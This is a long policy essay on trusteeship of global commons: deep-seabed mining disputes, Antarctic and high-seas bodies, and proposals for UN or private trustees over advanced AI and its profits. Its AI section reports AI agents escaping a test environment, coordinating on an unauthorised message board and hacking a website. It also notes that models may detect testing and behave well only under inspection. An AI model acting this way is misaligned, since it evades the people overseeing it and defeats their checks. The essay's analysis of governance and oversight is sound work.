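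A treaty does not normally bind a state that has not joined it, so the other governments have to show that the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law, which binds everyone. They have a reasonable case, since most states have joined the treaty and the United States itself voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration that the seabed was common heritage. But American governments have objected to the treaty's mining rules since the early 1980s, and a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can sometimes be exempt from it. No international court has settled the question.

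NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application in 2026, the first such certification since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had illegally withheld the supporting documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) gives their side). The company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

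The American government also awarded its first seabed exploration leases in November, covering 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Those leases do not challenge the Authority because they are in federal waters, where the United States controls the seabed.

### How the Authority and its members responded

The Authority has no ships or police, and it cannot fine a company that has no contract with it. It has some leverage over The Metals Company because two of the firm's subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, explore under contracts with the Authority. Greenpeace says the American application used data the subsidiaries collected under those contracts.

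In July 2025 the council of the International Seabed Authority ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. All 21 contractors replied that they had nothing to report, and two of them called the request unlawful. The technical commission singled out two contractors for further questions. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases, according to *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* (Antsygina, 2026).

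NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July 2026 they unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, but they let the inquiry continue (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the orders as preserving the Authority's power to supervise while setting conditions on how it does so. That seems right, and it is good for a trustee to answer to a court. But while the contractor obtained its order in six weeks, mankind, the beneficiary, cannot sue and has to rely on governments or the Authority to do so.

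In the same month, the Authority's council extended NORI's exploration contract. Several governments stressed that the extension did not clear the company, and the inquiry continues. The council gave the technical commission until July 2027 to provide the information the judges had ordered, although NOAA could issue a mining permit long before then.

Governments affirmed that only the Authority could regulate mining in the Area, and many called mining outside the treaty unlawful, but they could not agree on how to respond to it. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, had drafted questions they could put to the Chamber for an opinion, including whether the ban on appropriation binds states outside the treaty. Russia and China supported asking for an opinion, but many other governments wanted more time to consider the questions, so the assembly postponed the matter to 2027. Malta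 is coordinating work on the questions in the meantime.

Carvalho's question about members' duty not to recognise rights in minerals taken outside the treaty could matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a ship brings up nodules under an American permit and delivers them to a smelter in a member state. If that state must treat the nodules as mankind's property, it would have to turn the cargo away, and shipowners, insurers and banks in other member states would have reason to avoid the business. *The race to mine the seabed* (Clifford Chance, 2026) already warns investors that the competing frameworks create uncertainty. The duty would have much less effect if the whole chain from ship to buyer were American.

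Acting alone could also harm the United States. In testimony to Congress, Currie (2025), an international lawyer, argued that it would weaken American demands that other states obey the law of the sea on illegal fishing and naval navigation, and undermine the country's own claims to Arctic seabed. These harms are real but would develop slowly, and the administration evidently thinks a supply of critical metals matters more.

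### Palau and Nauru

Palau, the last trust territory, has become a leading opponent of seabed mining. On 29 July 2024, nine months before Trump's order, its president, Surangel Whipps Jr., asked the Authority's assembly for a moratorium. In *Statement Delivered by HE Surangel S. Whipps Jr., President of Palau* (Whipps, 2024), he noted that 1994 was a landmark year for both Palau's independence and the treaty, and called the seabed a treasure "to be held in trust for future generations". He compared a moratorium to a *bul*, a traditional ban that Palauan leaders use to close vulnerable places until they recover.

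Whipps used the language of trusteeship without nostalgia for the original system. He said that Palau had regained its independence after "four consecutive administrations of colonial rule", the last of which was the American trusteeship. He called seabed mining a new form of colonialism.

Nauru (which now calls itself Naoero), another former trust territory, takes the opposite view of what a trustee should do with the seabed. It sponsors NORI, and in 2026 its delegation told the assembly that a moratorium had no basis in the treaty. Nauru's experience of trusteeship was also unhappy. Foreign-run phosphate mining ruined much of the island, and Nauru later sued Australia over the damage.

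By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, over a quarter of the Authority's members, supported a moratorium, a pause or a ban. They are too few to impose one by vote, but those on the Authority's council can hold up the mining rules by refusing consensus. This is a risky way to protect the seabed, because the clause Nauru invoked lets a company apply without the rules, and the United States can use the delay as an argument for going ahead alone.

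### The Antarctic commission

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources has regulated fishing in the Southern Ocean since 1982. Its 27 members include the United States, Russia and China, and they decide all matters of substance by consensus. They created a protected area near the South Orkney Islands in 2009 and a much larger one, covering 1.55 million square kilometres, in the Ross Sea in 2016. China and Russia accepted the Ross Sea plan only after years of resistance, during which its sponsors shrank the area and limited its protection to 35 years. The two countries have since blocked protected areas in East Antarctica, the Weddell Sea and around the Antarctic Peninsula, including at the October 2025 meeting.

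When any member can block a decision, permanent rules tend to stay in force and temporary ones tend to lapse. In 2024 members of the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources failed to renew a measure that spread the krill catch over several areas, so ships could concentrate on the waters where penguins and whales feed. The overall limit of 620,000 tonnes stayed in force because it had no expiry date, and the 2025 season ended early when the fleet reached it.

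The commission has done better against ships from outside its membership. In the 1990s, illegal fishing fleets took large amounts of toothfish, which restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass. From 2000, members required papers showing where the fish had been caught and refused shipments without these papers. Illegal catches fell sharply over the following years, though naval patrols and prosecutions also helped.

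The United States later used import controls against an ally, Britain. In 2021 Russia blocked the toothfish catch limit around South Georgia. Britain licensed the fishery anyway, and the United States refused to admit the fish because the commission had not authorised the catch. Seabed states might do much the same with American nodules, but it would be harder for them, because the main markets for toothfish were members of the commission, while the United States could buy the metals itself.

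### The High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life beyond national waters, came into force on 17 January 2026. If its parties fail to reach consensus on a protected area, they can create it by a three-quarters vote, so one or two governments cannot block one, as they can in the Antarctic commission. A party can opt out only on limited grounds, and must then normally take equivalent measures of its own. Rich parties must also pay into a fund for poorer ones before anyone has profited from the genetic material of marine life, whereas the seabed regime has nothing to distribute until mining begins.

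To win agreement, the negotiators of the High Seas Treaty promised not to undermine existing organizations. The parties can establish protected areas, but they will largely have to ask the International Seabed Authority to act on mining and regional bodies to act on fishing quotas. After an environmental assessment, each government decides for itself whether an activity under its control may proceed. The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

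The treaty's parties are due to make its main institutional decisions at their first conference in early 2027. They will have to set up a scientific body, agree on finances and choose a home for the secretariat, which Belgium, Chile and China have offered to host. Until then the treaty has no protected areas, so compliance with them is untested.

### One trustee or several

| Trustee | What it legally controls | Who can defy or block it | What happens then |
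| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Seabed Authority | Mining of the international seabed by members and companies they sponsor | States outside the treaty, above all the United States | Protests, pressure on related contractors, possible refusal to recognise the minerals |
| Antarctic commission | Fishing in the Southern Ocean | Any member can block a new rule; outside ships can ignore the rules | The proposal fails; outside ships may lose access to members' markets |
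| High Seas Treaty | Protected areas, environmental assessments and sharing of genetic benefits | States outside the treaty, and parties that opt out on limited grounds | Not yet tested |

Supporters of a revived Trusteeship Council can point to the gaps between these bodies. The Eastern High Seas Pocket, a stretch of international waters in the Pacific, is a migration route for many species, and an American company has applied to mine there. In July 2026 Te Ipukarea Society, a Cook Islands conservation group, asked for the Authority to protect its seabed and for the parties to the High Seas Treaty to make it a marine protected area. Another organization manages fishing there. Malta's argument for one high-level trustee to coordinate the other bodies applies to places like this.

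Critics reply that a coordinating council would have added no power. Even if every ocean body agreed to close the Eastern High Seas Pocket, the American company would apply to NOAA as before. A higher council would not have removed the Russian and Chinese vetoes in the Antarctic commission either, because they come from a treaty that both countries would have to agree to change.

The United States belongs to the Trusteeship Council and has no veto there, which gives the Council one advantage over the Authority. De Marco expected a renewed Council to ensure that no state claimed the seabed. The other members could have outvoted the American delegate, but only to make recommendations. The United States already hears recommendations at the Authority's meetings in Kingston, where it attends as an observer and defends its policy. Binding power over the seabed would have required a Charter amendment,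 and an American government willing to ratify one could join the Law of the Sea Convention instead.

The critics are therefore right about defiance, but the supporters have a better case where governments belong to all the relevant treaties and the treaty bodies make conflicting decisions, for example if a mine approved by the Authority sent sediment into a protected area. Whipps (2026) raised the problem of drifting sediment in *Official Address to the International Seabed Authority General Assembly* when he returned to Kingston in July 2026. He asked for closer cooperation between the Authority and the High Seas Treaty, not for a new council above them.

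## Whether a trustee could hold advanced AI systems

Advanced AI does not fit the usual definition of a global commons, because it runs in data centres that companies own and governments can regulate. The deep seabed, by contrast, lies outside every country and had no owner when states put it under the Seabed Authority. Ramu Damodaran, a former UN official who represents the University for Peace at the UN, has nevertheless suggested AI as new work for the Trusteeship Council. In *The Opportunity in the Storm* (Damodaran, 2025), an article for a Vietnamese university journal, he called AI part of the global commons, a source of global public goods and a means of dealing with global risks, and asked, "Can a renewed Trusteeship Council be their trustee?"

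He appears to be the only writer who has proposed the Council by name for this purpose. Most people who want international control of AI would rather create a new body or use a different part of the UN.

### Damodaran's five functions

Damodaran wants the Council to concentrate on action and leave debate to the General Assembly. The Council would take its evidence from academic networks, which would collect and summarize research much as the UN's climate panel does. It would expect every country to carry out what states had agreed, including by regulating AI at home. It would work with international lenders and private funders to help countries that found this expensive, for example because AI systems use water that is scarce there. It would also act as a trustee of the future, by which Damodaran means preventing harm rather than correcting it.

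Most of this comes from SDG Action's earlier article on the Council and climate change, which lists the same five functions in nearly the same words. The AI version adds little beyond the points about regulation and water and a suggestion that countries copy AI projects that have worked elsewhere. The rule that no country may exempt itself fits AI less well than climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so the rule would place demands on all of them. Only a few countries have companies that build the most capable AI, so a rule for AI would depend almost entirely on whether those few accepted it.

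The climate article also argued that the word "areas" in Article 85 of the Charter need not mean territories. Damodaran quotes Article 85 but omits this argument. The argument was weak, but without it he does not explain how the Council could acquire a mandate over AI.

His best point is that an intergovernmental agency could deal with atomic energy because it was in the hands of governments, whereas AI is largely in the hands of companies. He quotes a senior UN official's remark that the big technology firms are like the permanent members of the Security Council. An AI agency would therefore need the help of people outside government. Yet none of his five functions gives the Council any direct power over a company, and the closest he comes is asking states to regulate.

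Damodaran also makes the nuclear precedent sound easier than it was. He describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as the immediate response to the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946. That resolution created a commission, which soon deadlocked, and the IAEA did not open until 1957.

### What "holding" AI could mean

Damodaran does not say what the Council would hold. A trustee could own the most capable AI systems and the computers that run them. It could instead supervise their current owners, or advise governments and companies without having power over either.

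A trustee that owned AI systems would be like the aunt in the earlier example of a private trust, who controls her nephew's house. A trustee that supervised them would be more like the court that checks her accounts, and one that advised on them would be like a family friend who knows about houses but whom the aunt can ignore. The old Trusteeship Council was a weak supervisor because it could question an administering authority but could not overrule it.

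### Ownership and the Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology once before. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. No state could veto the punishment of a violator.

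Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto. The commission backed the American approach at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

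The Baruch Plan failed in unusually favourable conditions. Only one government had atomic bombs, and it was offering to give them up on certain conditions. The raw material was scarce and physical, so an authority could have counted it. But neither side trusted the other to complete the exchange. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would not disarm until the inspectors were in place.

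A jointly owned AI project would face the same problem of who goes first, but with more parties. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Both governments and several competing companies would have to hand over systems that the governments regard as a source of national strength.

Proposals for such a project date mostly from 2023 and 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews three that would allow only an international laboratory to develop AI above a certain level. Two set that level by the number of calculations used to train a model.

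| Proposed by | Joint institution | What only it could develop | Outright ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolga Bilge | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Models trained with more than 10²³ calculations | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Multinational AGI Consortium | Models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations | None at a higher level |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues | International joint AI laboratory | Models above a "tolerable" level of risk | "Unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist |

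OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a looser version, in which major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join.

Companies have since trained models well beyond all the numerical limits in the table. If states applied those limits now, the joint laboratory would have to take over the main products of some of the world's most valuable companies, or governments would have to shut those products down. The Seabed Authority had no existing industry to take over when it started. States could set higher limits, but the companies would probably pass those too during the negotiations.

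Another objection is that, even if every government agreed, a single laboratory with the strongest AI in the world would be a great concentration of power. If the people who ran it became corrupt or careless, no rival could check them. Supporters reply that rivalry pushes companies to cut corners on safety, which is true, but they assume that states could govern the laboratory well. The Seabed Authority's members have spent years failing to agree on rules for mining, which is simpler than AI.

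### Supervision by an agency

OpenAI's main suggestion in 2023 was that AI far more capable than people would eventually need an international supervisor like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The supervisor would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards, and restrict how companies used them. Companies could develop systems below that level without a licence.

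The best-known version with a UN connection came from the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents that is not itself a UN organ. The council convened nine experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project think tank, chaired the panel, and its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel published its report in May 2025 and submitted it to the Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

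The experts wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on four ideas. An observatory would track progress and give governments early warning. A certification system would identify secure and trustworthy AI. States would negotiate a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. The UN would also study whether an AGI agency was feasible. Long extracts in the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) show that the experts wanted the convention to sort AI by risk, with standards and licences for the lower levels and joint research facilities for the higher ones. Their plan thus moves from supervision towards shared ownership as the danger grows.

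They were cautious about the agency. They called AGI "far more complex than nuclear energy" to govern and asked only for a study, which had not begun a year later. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former presidents, Glenn (2026) still asked member states to request the special session and suggested that a group of willing countries carry out the study themselves.

Other critics of the agency model object to its breadth. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that the problems AI raises vary too much between fields for one agency to handle, and that the UN should update its existing institutions. This is a good argument against an agency for AI in general, which would have to deal with school software as well as cyberattacks. It is a weaker argument against an agency that inspects only the few most capable systems, as OpenAI proposed.

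Scholefield and colleagues suggest a treaty that would not need a large central agency. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a limit, along with their developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Several countries already have such institutes. But an institute that belongs to the government of a leading AI country might hesitate to stop that country's biggest company, so the other institutes would need some way to insist on a pause.

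Support for supervision grew in 2026, including among AI companies. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of the most capable AI. Bengio called for licensing (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the speeches.

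The American government was less willing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month President Trump had executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China has taken the other side and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the China-based World Internet Conference, argues for a system centred on the UN. China risks little by supporting global governance while the United States refuses it, so it is hard to tell how much inspection China would accept.

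### The panel and the Dialogue

States have so far agreed only to advisory arrangements for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to respond. It created both by resolution, without amending the Charter.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity (UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*). Bengio is one of its two chairs. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and also publishes short briefs. In September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their test environment in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The panel thus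 gave every government an account of a serious incident within about two months, which is fast for the UN.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the main difficulty is that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on anything substantial harder.

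Together the two bodies do much of what António Guterres had in mind for the Trusteeship Council in 2021. The Dialogue is a forum where governments meet companies and civil society to discuss a long-term global risk, and the panel supplies the evidence that Damodaran wanted from academic networks. The Trusteeship Council would therefore have little to add as an adviser on AI. States took a similar approach in 1999, when they met Kofi Annan's wish for an environmental forum by setting up a new one under the Assembly.

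The panel's advice also has limits. In a message quoted in Glenn's May 2026 slides, Bengio said the panel had no working group on AGI. Most members worried more about present harms, inequality and human rights. Some, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, resisted discussing loss of control over AI, which they thought hypothetical. That resistance may have eased since, given the September brief on escaped agents.

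Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make anyone act on what it learns. Nighat Dad, a former panel member, says in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and the governments that host them. Guterres evidently wants more than advice. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). But he is about to step down, so his successor will have to persuade states to develop it.

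### An AI company under the old procedures

The Trusteeship Council's procedures were modest, and states might accept them for AI more readily than an inspectorate with power to shut down a laboratory. Suppose the United States agreed to place Alder, an imaginary Californian company with one of the world's most capable models, under trusteeship. Alder would be the administering authority, like the United States in Palau. (Article 81 of the Charter reserves that role for states and the UN itself, so on paper the American government would have to fill it and delegate the work to Alder.)

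The Council would begin with its questionnaire, asking what models Alder had trained, what dangerous abilities its tests had found, who was using the models and what had gone wrong. Alder would answer in an annual report, and its chief executive would take questions in public. This part of the old system transfers fairly well. Companies would find it harder to keep quiet about bad results if the Council asked them all the same questions every year.

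The annual timetable, however, suits a Pacific island better than an AI company. If Alder reported each January, the Council would hear about a July break-out six months late, when Alder might already have replaced the model involved. Scholefield and colleagues cite some researchers who think regulators may need to revise limits on computing power every couple of months. The Council could demand reports of serious incidents within days, but its members would also have to meet and respond that quickly.

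Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the Council's only real sanction was publicity. Alder would refuse to publish its training methods, since competitors would copy them, and it should not publish a test showing exactly how its model could help make a biological weapon. The Council could read such material in private, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear secrets, but a body that relies on embarrassment loses most of its influence when it cannot publish what it finds.

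The trustee would receive far more petitions than the 212 written ones the Council examined in its last six years or so. If Alder had 500 million users and one in a million complained each year, the trustee would receive 500 petitions annually. Many of the people with most reason to complain would not know it. A man whose insurer turns him down may have no idea that Alder's model made the assessment, whereas the Marshallese could see what the nuclear tests had done to them. The best-informed petitioners would be Alder's own employees. They would need a promise of anonymity, which the old rules did not offer because the Council examined petitions in consultation with the administering authority.

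Visiting missions would struggle to observe anything useful. In Palau, observers could watch people vote and judge whether anyone had pressured them, but in Alder's data centre they would see rows of machines. To learn what the model can do, they would have to test it, and testing is still unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Glenn's slides cite evidence that one model could often detect when it was being tested, so a model might behave well only during inspections. The old practice of agreeing visit dates in advance would make this worse, because Alder could have its best-behaved version ready.

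A territory also stays in one place, whereas an AI model can be copied. Alder's model is a file of numbers, usually called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. If a thief copied the file or Alder published it, the Council would be supervising one copy among many. Publishing weights is already a normal way to distribute AI. In November 2026 the UN panel advised countries that they could build expertise by adapting models with published weights (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). This helps poorer countries but makes a trustee's job harder, because no one can recall a published model.

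Computing hardware is easier to supervise. Scholefield and colleagues quote other researchers who describe it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and few companies can make the most advanced chips. A trustee that tracked large data centres could at least learn who was able to train the next Alder model, though tracking would do little about models already in circulation.

The trust would also have no agreed end point. The original trusteeships aimed at self-government for the inhabitants. If the model took the inhabitants' place in the analogy, self-government would mean freeing it from human control, which most supporters of supervision want to prevent. If the beneficiaries are people in general, the trust might end when scientists could show that such systems were reliably safe, or when so many countries had them that supervising one company was pointless. Alder's owners would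 want to know which condition applied before they signed.

### Anthropic's private trust

The AI company Anthropic has created a real trust over itself, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing proportion of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their task is to help it develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

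The trustees have partial control over the people who own Claude and manage it from day to day, but do neither themselves. This arrangement is more practical than UN ownership because directors can see confidential information, meet at short notice and replace the chief executive. The trustees' shares also give them a right that a court can recognise.

The trust is weaker in other respects. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who choose their own successors. Under the terms the company described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company and certain long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust, but the general public cannot, even though the trust is meant to benefit humanity.

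The trust also covers only one firm. If the trustees made Anthropic delay a dangerous model, its competitors could carry on. Each could set up its own trust, but none has to, and the trustees of different companies would have no authority to agree on a common limit.

### Four tests of a credible trustee

People would have reason to rely on a trustee of AI if it had a legal right to what it held, could enforce its decisions, did not depend on those it supervised, and had to answer to the beneficiaries.

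Legal title to AI would be much harder for a trustee to acquire than title to the seabed, because companies already own their models and machines. In the United States, the Constitution would entitle them to compensation if the government took this property. Damodaran's description of AI as part of the global commons does not change who owns it. Supervision is a far more realistic aim than ownership, because a supervisor does not need title. National regulators inspect aircraft and medicines that belong to private companies, and governments could give an international agency similar rights by treaty.

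Enforcement depends on the states that host the companies, and the most instructive precedent is the trusteeship of the Pacific islands. The United States administered the islands as a strategic area and could veto the Security Council's decisions about them. The trusteeship agreement also let it close parts of the territory for security reasons and decide how far the UN's rights to reports, petitions and visits applied there. In December 1947 it closed Enewetak Atoll to prepare for nuclear tests, so the trust restrained it least in the activity from which the islanders most needed protection.

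A government that accepted international supervision of AI would probably ask for similar terms. It could open its companies' public chatbots to inspectors but, citing national security, close off what a trustee would most need to see, including military models, the newest systems and the data centres where companies train them.

Some people who want strict controls on AI have accepted a veto to win agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would create a technical body to run the controls and let any member of the treaty's Executive Council veto that body's decisions. According to its commentary, the most powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. That is probably true, and Baruch's attempt to remove the veto helped to defeat his plan. But a veto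 would leave the trustee unable to act against the governments most likely to need restraining.

A trust with a veto can still be useful. The United States answered the Council's questions for decades, let observers watch Palau's votes and eventually ended the trusteeship. It would have been less likely to do these things if it had annexed the islands. A similar trust over AI might produce regular reports and some outside testing, but it would be a mistake to rely on it in an emergency.

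The Trusteeship Council is not very independent, because its five members include the United States and China. Companies from those countries would have no seat on the Council and no duty to appear before it. The UN panel is more independent because its members do not represent governments, although Bengio's account suggests that ties to industry still matter. A supervisory agency would need scarce specialists, many of whom work for the companies or hope to. It could pay well and bar inspectors from joining a company they had recently inspected, but it would still depend on a few governments for money and access.

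Of the existing arrangements, the Global Dialogue gives beneficiaries the most voice, because every government can speak there. But governments may not speak for the people AI affects, and some use AI against their own citizens. The old right of petition was better in this respect, because individuals could write to the Council about the authority that ruled them. A new agency could copy this right and add a body with the power to order a remedy, which the Marshallese lacked.

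### Can a weak forum grow?

Supporters of a UN role accept many of these criticisms but think a weak body can become stronger. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped create the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that a review in 2027 or 2028 could give them "more teeth" to work on norms and principles. He added that states need not wait for the review, because any of them can propose a resolution to the Assembly at any time.

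The IAEA is the most encouraging example. For years it mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that its inspectors had missed, states drew up a protocol that gave the agency much wider access in the countries that accepted it. An AI agency might likewise begin with incident reports and gain powers after a serious accident.

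But the IAEA grew largely because the nuclear powers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and those powers do not have to accept the same inspections. If AI supervision developed the same way, the United States and China might agree to close inspection of everyone else while their own companies carried on much as before. That could still slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would protect people least from the countries where the risk is greatest. The Trusteeship Council is not an encouraging precedent either, since it never gained the power to give orders in its 47 years of work.

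The best argument for optimism is that the leading countries have begun to agree about some risks. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents. At the Security Council, Amodei recommended starting with agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Agreements like these would give a supervisor something definite to check, and they would require less of Washington and Beijing than placing their companies under a trust.

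Oweke complained that AI companies call on governments to act together on safety but have not taken a serious part in UN discussions of AI. A company that wanted outside supervision could answer a common questionnaire and admit inspectors without waiting for a treaty. Wider powers would still need American support, and Oweke called winning it "an extremely uphill task".

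## Whether a trustee could hold the benefits of AI

Money earned from AI would be much easier to hold in trust than the AI systems themselves. A company can transfer cash or shares to a trustee, an auditor can count them, and a court can order the company to pay what it owes. The trustee would not need to control or understand the technology, just as a trustee can collect rent for a beneficiary while someone else looks after the house.

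She would still need a tenant who paid. Every plan for sharing AI's wealth depends on someone giving up profits, shares or computing power.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits so large that no company could earn them without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely and owe nothing until it earned them.

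The payments would work like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. The thresholds are set as fractions of world output, so they would rise as the world economy grew.

| Slice of the company's annual profit | Share it gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% of world output | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of world output | 20% |
| Above 10% of world output | 50% |

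In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It pays 1% of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion and 20% of anything above that. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

In 2019, the promise would have had an expected cost of about $650 million for a company that had a 1% chance of such profits and discounted future payments by 10% a year. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the low expected cost made the promise lawful, because American courts give directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by how it looked when it was made. They compared the promise to stock options, which can be worth little when a company grants them and billions later.

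This argument has weakened as AI companies have grown. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher 2026) describes a company whose investors plainly expect very large profits. If the chance of a windfall were 10%, the same promise would cost about $6.5 billion, and shareholders would have more reason to object. No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, and the cheapest time to do so has probably passed.

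### The Windfall Trust

O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would distribute the money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed one answer in *The Windfall Trust*, which outlines a fund that would belong to all of humanity. Everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. The fund would pay the poorest people first and eventually provide a minimum income for everyone. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

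Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, thinks the original clause is "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova suggests that a global fund could raise money by owning shares in AI companies, collecting fees from employers that replace much of their workforce with AI, or receiving part of governments' taxes on AI's gains. Share ownership is harder for companies to evade than a promise based on profits, but the fund would have to obtain the shares early and guess which companies would end up with the wealth.

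Her models are local. Alaska typically pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil revenues, though the state can cut the payments when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up. In both places one government controls the source of the money and knows who its members are, and a global fund would have neither advantage.

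The Windfall Trust now works mainly on policy, and the global fund remains a plan. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of proposals for governments, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the organization a "policy accelerator". In August 2026 it received one of 14 OpenAI grants, which together provided $1 million and up to $1 million in computing credits (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). It is using the grant for working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and for a new group on international coordination. The groups are due to report in 2027.

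### The OpenAI Foundation

One charity already holds a large amount of AI wealth for a stated public purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and had about 26% of it, plus rights to more shares. Microsoft's slightly larger stake of 27% was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

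The Foundation's tax filing for 2025, obtained by The New York Times, valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its share rights at $26.8 billion, according to the newspaper's report as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the Foundation still owned 26% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, its equity would be worth $325 billion, but new investors have probably reduced its stake.

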